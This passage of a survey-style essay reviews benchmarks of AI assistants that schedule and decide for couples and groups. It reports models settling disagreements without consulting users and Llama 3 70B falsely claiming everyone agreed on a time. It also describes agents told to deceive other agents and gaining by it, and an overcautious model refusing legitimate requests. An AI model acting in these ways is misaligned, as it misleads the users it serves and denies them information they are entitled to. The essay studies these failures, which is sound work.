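Option C has the highest total rating because Eli loves it, but Dana would hate it. Option D is best for whoever is less satisfied. The ratings don't determine which option is fairer, so somebody has to choose a rule.

Du gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus 1,200 cases where these two rules disagreed. When the prompt didn't mention who should choose the rule, the models recommended a single option in 93% to 98% of cases. When the user asked them not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, they decided anyway in only one of 3,600 responses. They almost always explained what each rule would recommend and asked which one to use. A short instruction can therefore stop a model from settling a couple's disagreement without asking, at least when both partners have stated their ratings.

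When allowed to choose a rule for randomly generated ratings, GPT and Qwen picked the option with the highest total about 80% of the time, and Claude did so 53% of the time. All three applied either rule perfectly when told which to use. In a separate test that didn't specify a rule, repeating an identical prompt changed the recommendation in 8% to 20% of cases, so a couple who let the model decide could end up in a different city if they asked again. In Du's prompts, one user gives the instruction for both people. An assistant for couples would need to confirm that Eli had also agreed to let it decide.

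People may accept a model's choice of rule for some groups. In *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026), 284 participants assessed recommendations for several kinds of group. For groups with a minority or rival coalitions, letting a model pick the rule did better than some fixed rules. A couple has neither, and the participants judged scenarios rather than living with the results.

A joint ranking can also hide an unequal bargain. *Moving to Opportunity, Together* (Jayachandran, Nassal and colleagues, 2025) examines couples in Germany and Sweden who moved to a new area. In the first five years after a move, men's earnings rose by 11% in Germany and 5% in Sweden, while women's rose by 3% in Germany and fell by 1% in Sweden, according to Chicago Booth's *Work Relocations Aggravate the Gender Pay Gap*. Men's higher earning potential doesn't fully explain the difference. German men still gained more when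 the woman had the higher potential, although the gap narrowed in Sweden, according to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute. Based on their model, the researchers suggest that households act as if a woman's income were worth less than a man's.

Learning from past choices, which worked well for individuals, would carry this imbalance forward. *It's complicated* (2026) notes that researchers who see only a couple's joint decisions can't directly recover either partner's preferences. An assistant that knows Dana and Eli once moved for Eli's job can't tell from this whether Dana wanted to go, so it has to ask her, preferably at least once without Eli present.

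Couples sometimes work out what they want by talking, so asking each partner separately and averaging the answers isn't enough either. In *Choosing Together*, Bilau, Baru and colleagues (2026) watched four married couples design kitchen cabinets for a home where one spouse had cognitive problems and the other had physical needs. The couples talked through some of their disagreements before choosing. Four couples are too few to show how common this is, but they show how an interview with one spouse could miss something.

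*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) compared helping people together with helping them separately. Groups of real people had to identify the best candidate from information scattered among them. A language model that assisted the whole group was better at bringing out the relevant facts, while models that assisted members individually were better at turning limited knowledge into the right decision. The task had a correct answer, which a couple's choice between Boston and New York may not have.

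A cautious assistant could ask each partner separately about a few pairs of jobs, show them where they differ if both consent, and store a joint ranking only when both accept it. None of these studies tried this with couples applying for linked places. Such a test would need real partners, because a simulated couple disagrees only as much as its designers specify.

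## Tests of AI assistants that schedule for several people

A meeting requires everyone who has to attend to be free at the same time. If Ana and Ben need to hold a budget review together, ten o'clock is valuable to Ana only if Ben gets ten o'clock too. This is a complementarity, like the couple's two jobs in Boston. An assistant doesn't have to infer this link, because it is given in the request.

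Requests usually don't mention when one person's preferences or availability depend on another's. Eli may want to attend an optional briefing only if Dana does. Or suppose the two have a small child, and either can work until six as long as the other goes home. Both calendars show five o'clock as free, so an assistant that relies on them may schedule both Dana and Eli for meetings then. The couple has ruled out only one of four combinations (both working late), but two separate calendars can't represent that. Leaving five o'clock open on both allows all four combinations, and blocking it on one rules out two.

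An assistant has to find out when people's preferences are linked and then respect that link while it builds the schedule. Researchers published several tests of scheduling assistants in 2026, but nearly all of them cover only links stated in the request.

### One assistant for everyone

As the first section explained, the weighted sum of utilities that Yang and colleagues use to describe a shared assistant can represent a joint preference only if utilities depend on the whole schedule. Suppose an assistant is choosing between two times for a briefing. Ana must attend, and attendance is optional for the others. Everyone has equal weight, and a time is worth 2 points to someone who prefers it, 1 to someone who can attend but doesn't prefer it, and 0 to someone who won't attend.

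| | Ten o'clock | Two o'clock |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 |
| Dana | 0 | 1 |
| Eli, judged by his own calendar | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 |
| Eli, who comes only if Dana does | 0 | 1 |
| Corrected total | 2 | 3 |

Two o'clock is better than ten, because Dana is busy at ten and Eli would not attend without Dana. Ten would be better if Eli's utility depended only on his own calendar.

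Eli could get the right result from an ordinary list of times by leaving out ten o'clock, but he would need to know that Dana was busy then, and unlike the assistant, he may not have her calendar. Storing his condition is also safer than storing his edited list, because the list would be wrong as soon as Dana's morning became free.

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, Muses-Bench, includes 216 meeting scenarios. They use only part of the formula's range, because everyone has equal weight and the final time must suit every required participant. A language model plays the participants, while the model being tested collects their available times, negotiates and announces a time. In half the scenarios, the participants state all their available times at the start, and in the other half the tested model has to ask for some of them.

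Of the 26 models, GLM-5.3 did best, finding a valid time in 80.1% of scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash found one in 73.1%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 69.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 68.5%, while two older Llama models did so in about 23%. Most models did worse when people revealed their availability in stages; GLM-5.3's success rate, for example, fell from 85.2% to 75.0%.

A further experiment suggests a bigger difficulty. Yang and colleagues kept the calendars the same but had a single organiser answer for all the participants:

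| Model | Participants answer, all times given | Participants answer, in stages | Organiser answers, all times given | Organiser answers, in stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.4% | 59.3% | 89.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 56.5% | 94.4% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 68.9% | 70.7% | 90.3% | 85.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.0% | 50.9% | 76.9% | 80.6% |

Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points, more than the models usually lost when information came in stages. Yang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is keeping track of several independent people. A single organiser may also haggle less than a group, which would make the task easier too. If Yang and colleagues are right, conditions that link two people are likely to cause trouble, because the assistant has to attach each condition to both speakers and recheck it whenever either one's plans change.

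In one failed conversation, a participant, Rupert, said he could meet only at 11:00 or 14:00 on Wednesday. Llama 3 70B announced that everyone had agreed on 10:30 and told Rupert that the time worked for him too. A model that overrides such a plain statement can't be relied on to respect a condition about another person.

The exact success rates depend on which model plays the participants. When GPT-4o mini replaced DeepSeek V3 in that role, the success rates of three tested models fell by 3 to 28 percentage points. Success rates also fell as groups grew from 2 people to 20.

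### One assistant for each person

With personal assistants, nobody sees all the calendars. Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CalBench*, gave five language-model agents a private calendar each, with 16 time slots. Five meetings arrive one after another, and each involves three of the five agents. Errands fill between 60% and 100% of a calendar at the start, and some of them can't move. Every meeting goes through four steps:

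1. The agents exchange messages, privately or in a group chat.
2. Agents outside the meeting can move an earlier appointment that is in the way.
3. Each participant's agent separately enters the meeting in its own calendar and moves whatever it needs to.
4. A program checks that all three agents chose the same slot, and that every earlier meeting is still at one time for everyone in it.

The agents therefore have to record the same slot for a meeting. If two of them write down slot 6 and the third writes down slot 7, the meeting fails. Moving an existing meeting requires the same agreement from everyone who was going to attend it.

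For comparison, a constraint solver with access to every calendar finds the schedule with the lowest penalty for moving things. In half of the 90 tasks, the penalty for every move is 1 point, and in the rest, the penalty for moving an errand is 1, 2 or 3 points. The avoidable cost is the penalty for an agent's user minus that user's share of the penalty in the solver's schedule.

| Model | Meetings scheduled, equal costs | Meetings scheduled, varied costs | Avoidable cost, varied costs | Privacy loss, varied costs |
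|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 93.3% | 79.3% | 0.53 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.6% | 84.4% | 0.38 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.2% | 78.5% | 0.59 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% | 81.7% | 0.36 | 8.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.7% | 84.2% | 0.43 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 83.2% | 76.8% | 1.49 | 4.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% | 77.0% | 0.24 | 3.5 |

Different models played together, so each model's row partly reflects its teammates. The cost column counts only meetings that took place, which makes a model that often fails look better than it is. Several of these models are now dated, and newer ones would probably schedule more meetings.

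The privacy column measures how much the other agents learned about when someone was busy. An observer starts with a belief of ½ that a given slot is occupied. If that belief moves to b, the privacy loss for the slot is |b − ½|, and the total loss is the sum over all slots. Zou and colleagues estimated the beliefs by asking the agents what they had learned, counted only changes towards the truth, and treated the result as a lower bound. No agent revealed the private reason for an appointment.

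Simple programs show the extremes of this trade-off. In one, every participant sends the organiser the cost of each slot, and the organiser picks the slot with the lowest total. It scheduled every meeting, with an average avoidable cost of 0.26 when costs were equal and 0.32 when they varied. Another disclosed nothing by its own privacy measure but scheduled fewer than half the meetings.

The first program adds up separate lists, just like the assistant that split Dana and Eli between Boston and New York. If a five o'clock slot is convenient for Dana only when Eli goes home, she can't record that in her list. This is a drawback even for an office that doesn't mind sharing inconvenience, for which the program otherwise seems the obvious choice.

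GPT-5.4 Mini reported available times at least as often as the other models, but it mentioned its costs or constraints in only 6.3% of the messages that Zou and colleagues examined, compared with 29.2% for the others. It also had the highest avoidable cost and the most uneven division of the burden. The missing information may have contributed to these results, because the other agents could see when its user was free but not which changes would burden that user. However, this is a correlation in one model. Llama 4 Maverick combined the lowest privacy loss with the fairest division, so privacy and fairness don't always conflict.

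### Assistants whose users want different times

All the agents in CalBench try to keep the total cost down, whereas Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (May 2026) gives two assistants opposite goals. Each free slot has a value between 0 and 1 for the user, and the person requesting the meeting ranks the slots in reverse order. At least three slots are free for both people. The requester's assistant first proposes a time when the user is busy, and the two assistants then negotiate for up to ten rounds.

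An assistant scores 1 if it gets its user's favourite available slot and 0 if it gets the requester's favourite. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash almost always booked a meeting, but their average scores were below ½. Instructing the models to consult every source and argue for the user raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.21 but barely changed GPT-4.1's. Microsoft Research also reports that every model both scored at least ½ and followed a careful process in most calendar tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the low averages unless the two results cover different prompts.

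This is a useful test of whether an assistant gives in too easily to a stranger. Like Li and Shi's tests, it doesn't show how a couple's two assistants would work together, because the two users in the test have opposed interests. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes training a small model on this calendar task and five other negotiation settings. Such training could teach an assistant to bargain with a spouse's assistant as it would with a seller's, unless it also includes negotiations in which both sides want each other to benefit. Microsoft Research lists group scheduling and attention to relationships as work still to do.

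Assistants can also get their users a better time by lying. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had one agent try to get its user's preferred slot from another. Instructions to deceive raised its average result by nearly 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, while persuasion and threats gained little overall because more negotiations ended without a deal. Linked preferences are easy to invent. If Eli's assistant says he can come only if Dana does, that may be true, or it may be an attempt to move the meeting to a day when Dana is free. An assistant shared by the whole group can ask Eli himself, but one working for someone else usually can't.

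### Why privacy makes links harder to see

An ordinary shared calendar shows that someone is busy but not why. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) builds this principle into a benchmark of shared workplace assistants. For example, scheduling a meeting may require knowing that an employee is unavailable from ten to eleven, but not that they have a medical appointment.

Removing the reason from a calendar entry does no harm if the appointment is fixed. But suppose Eli is busy at five because Dana has a meeting then and he has to collect their child. If Dana's meeting moves to the morning, Eli becomes free. An assistant that receives only "busy" lacks this link between their schedules before it computes anything, so it treats the hour as closed and may tell Eli's colleagues that no time is available.

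The assistant could leave out the explanation and say only that Eli is free at five if Dana isn't working. That still tells his colleagues something about Dana, who may not want them to know that she and Eli live together. Gupta and colleagues label each fact by whether the task needs it and by who may see it. Both labels are necessary for a fact like Eli's condition, which the schedule depends on but most people in the meeting have no right to know.

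A single assistant that serves everyone can use Eli's condition to choose a time and announce only the time. With personal assistants, one has to tell another about the condition, or the two must find a time by trial and error. But the single assistant has access to everyone's information, so privacy depends entirely on its judgement. Gupta and colleagues found that even the best models they tested didn't reliably filter out inappropriate information. Dividing the data among several agents reduced the violations considerably, largely because the agents shared less information overall, including facts the task required.

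Several benchmarks give agents instructions that would hide links between people's plans. Zou and colleagues told their agents not to reveal details of errands to people outside a meeting. *MASBench* (2026) gives each agent only its own free intervals and tells it to judge proposals by the arithmetic alone. These rules are reasonable for the tasks, but an agent following them could hardly discover that one person's free hour depended on another's plans.

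A better rule would depend on who is asking. *AgentSocialBench* (2026) includes tasks where an agent may give medical details to close family but only a general account to acquaintances. Similarly, Eli's assistant might tell Dana's assistant about the child but tell his manager's assistant only which hours he can offer.

Too much caution would cause problems too. In a separate Muses-Bench test, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never disclosed restricted information, but it met only 60.4% of requests from people entitled to an answer. An assistant that behaved this way might refuse to tell Eli whether Dana was coming, even though she had agreed he could know.

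### The tests that come closest

*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of group holiday planning that includes couples and families. It has 650 tasks for groups of two to six people, such as married couples, three couples travelling together, and grandparents with their children and grandchildren. Each traveller has preferences about budget, transport, hotels, sights, food and the pace of the trip. The assistant learns these in a group chat and then writes an itinerary.

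None of the preference fields refers to another traveller, so a grandmother can insist on a museum or refuse hot pot but can't ask to spend the afternoon with her grandson. The benchmark represents closeness by giving partners similar tastes, which isn't the same as a joint preference. Two strangers can both love museums without wanting to visit one together, and a couple may want to spend the day together even if their tastes differ.

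The score also doesn't depend on who is with whom. An assistant can resolve a disagreement by splitting the group for an activity, and each split into K subgroups lowers the score by K − 1 points. If three couples split between a beach and a temple for an afternoon, the penalty is 1 point whether every couple stays together or every couple is separated. An assistant trained to maximise this score would therefore have no incentive to keep couples together.

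The models had trouble even with individual preferences. DeepSeek V4 Pro uncovered 64% of them, and none of the other eight models uncovered more than 31%. No more than 12% of any model's itineraries passed all nine basic checks, which cover problems such as opening hours, hotel nights and overlapping activities. The simulated travellers stated a preference only when the assistant addressed them or a plan violated something they cared about strongly, so real families might be easier to plan for.

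A benchmark in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario in which one person's task depends on another's availability. Maya is due to present to a client, and her colleague Leo may present only if she can't attend. Each person's AI agent has this rule, but only Maya's has information about whether she can attend. Each scenario in the benchmark has two versions that differ in one private fact, chosen so that no plan is right in both. Here, Leo should review Maya's slides if she can attend and give the presentation if she can't.

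After the conversation, each agent separately records the agreement. A program checks that the records match and that the plan meets everyone's private conditions, and a language model checks that the conversation supports the plan. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 82.5% of cases across six kinds of task, including scheduling, compared with 80.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 51.3% for GPT-4o. The other agent was always Qwen3-8B, a small model, which may have caused some of the failures.

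Of the conversations that a language model rated at least 8 out of 10 for achieving the goal, 36% failed these checks, so an assistant can sound good and schedule badly. For example, it could have a warm, attentive conversation with Dana and Eli and still book them into the same late hour.

Here is what a person's result depends on in each of these tests:

| Test | What counts for each person | Can it depend on another person's outcome? |
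|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, meetings | Whether the time suits them | Only because everyone needs the same time |
| Zou and colleagues | The cost of moves in their own calendar | Only because everyone needs the same time |
| Microsoft Research, calendars | The value of the slot to them | Only because both need the same time |
| Smith and colleagues, scheduling | Whether they get their preferred slot | Only because both need the same time |
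| Cheng and colleagues | Their own tastes, budget and pace | No, apart from the flat penalty for splitting up |
| Kang and colleagues | Their private conditions and the public rules | Yes, in the example with Maya and Leo |

Even the task in the last row gives an explicit rule, which concerns what Leo is allowed to do rather than what he wants. None of these tests measures whether an assistant can find out that one person's wish to attend depends on someone else.

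Kang and colleagues' paired versions would be a good basis for such a test. In the briefing example, an evaluator could keep the calendars the same and change only whether Eli's attendance depends on Dana's. The right time would be ten o'clock in one version and two o'clock in the other. An assistant that never asks about such links would give the same answer both times and get one version wrong, however well it handled the calendars.

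### Who chooses how to combine preferences

The meeting scenarios in Muses-Bench give everyone equal weight, but an office may never have discussed whose preferences should count for more. In Du's study, described in the previous section, models usually settled a disagreement between two people without asking, unless told not to.

The same experiments show how well models recognise when they need to consult the user. Du told the models to do so if different reasonable methods could lead to different choices. When both people had the same favourite, GPT-5.6 Sol recommended it without consulting the user in every case, Claude Sonnet 5 in 98.5% and Qwen 3.6 Plus in 82.8%.

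The models differed much more when the two people had different favourites but one option won under both of Du's rules, because it had the highest total rating and the best rating for the less satisfied person. Claude recommended that option in 65.3% of cases, Qwen in 20.3% and GPT in 1.0%. GPT's caution is defensible, since other fair rules might give a different result. But an office assistant that consulted everyone whenever two people had different favourite times would soon become annoying.

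Telling the assistant to decide for itself produces quick answers but not a consistent policy. With this permission the models always chose. How often they favoured the highest total depended on the model, as the previous section mentioned, and also on the data:

| Model | Random ratings | Real film ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.2% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.8% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 81.0% | 86.0% |

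An office could avoid this by choosing a rule for routine meetings and asking the assistant to consult people only about exceptions.

The film ratings contain no links because nobody rated watching a film with a particular person. Both rules could account for links if people rated complete schedules, but a week has too many possible schedules to rate, so the assistant still has to ask about links directly.

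### Products and the protocols that connect them

Scheduling assistants are already in use. Microsoft Research mentions Claude Cowork and Google Gemini as agents that can manage email and calendars. Google's CC, mentioned in the first section, serves whole households. This shows that several people can share an agent, but not that the agent can store a preference that two of them hold jointly.

Personal assistants from different companies also need a common way to communicate. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) argues that the two main standards weren't designed for this. The Model Context Protocol connects an agent to tools, and the Agent-to-Agent protocol lets one agent delegate work to others. Both assume that a single person or organisation controls all the agents. That assumption fails when family members' assistants plan a trip together, because no one assistant has authority over the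 others.

Qian and colleagues propose a protocol in which agents announce what they intend to do before they do it, so that a coordinator can spot conflicts. Two features could help preserve links. An agent can submit several changes that must all go through or all fail, so it could book two places for a couple without the risk of getting only one. The protocol also counts broken dependencies and contradicted assumptions as conflicts. If Eli's assistant had recorded that his booking depended on Dana's, the coordinator could have raised an alarm when she cancelled.

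But Qian and colleagues leave conflict detection to whoever builds the coordinator. A program that checks only whether two agents have claimed the same hour would detect no problem when Dana cancels, since her cancellation frees an hour and leaves Eli's booking unchanged. For the system to detect the problem, someone has to specify that the two bookings belong together.
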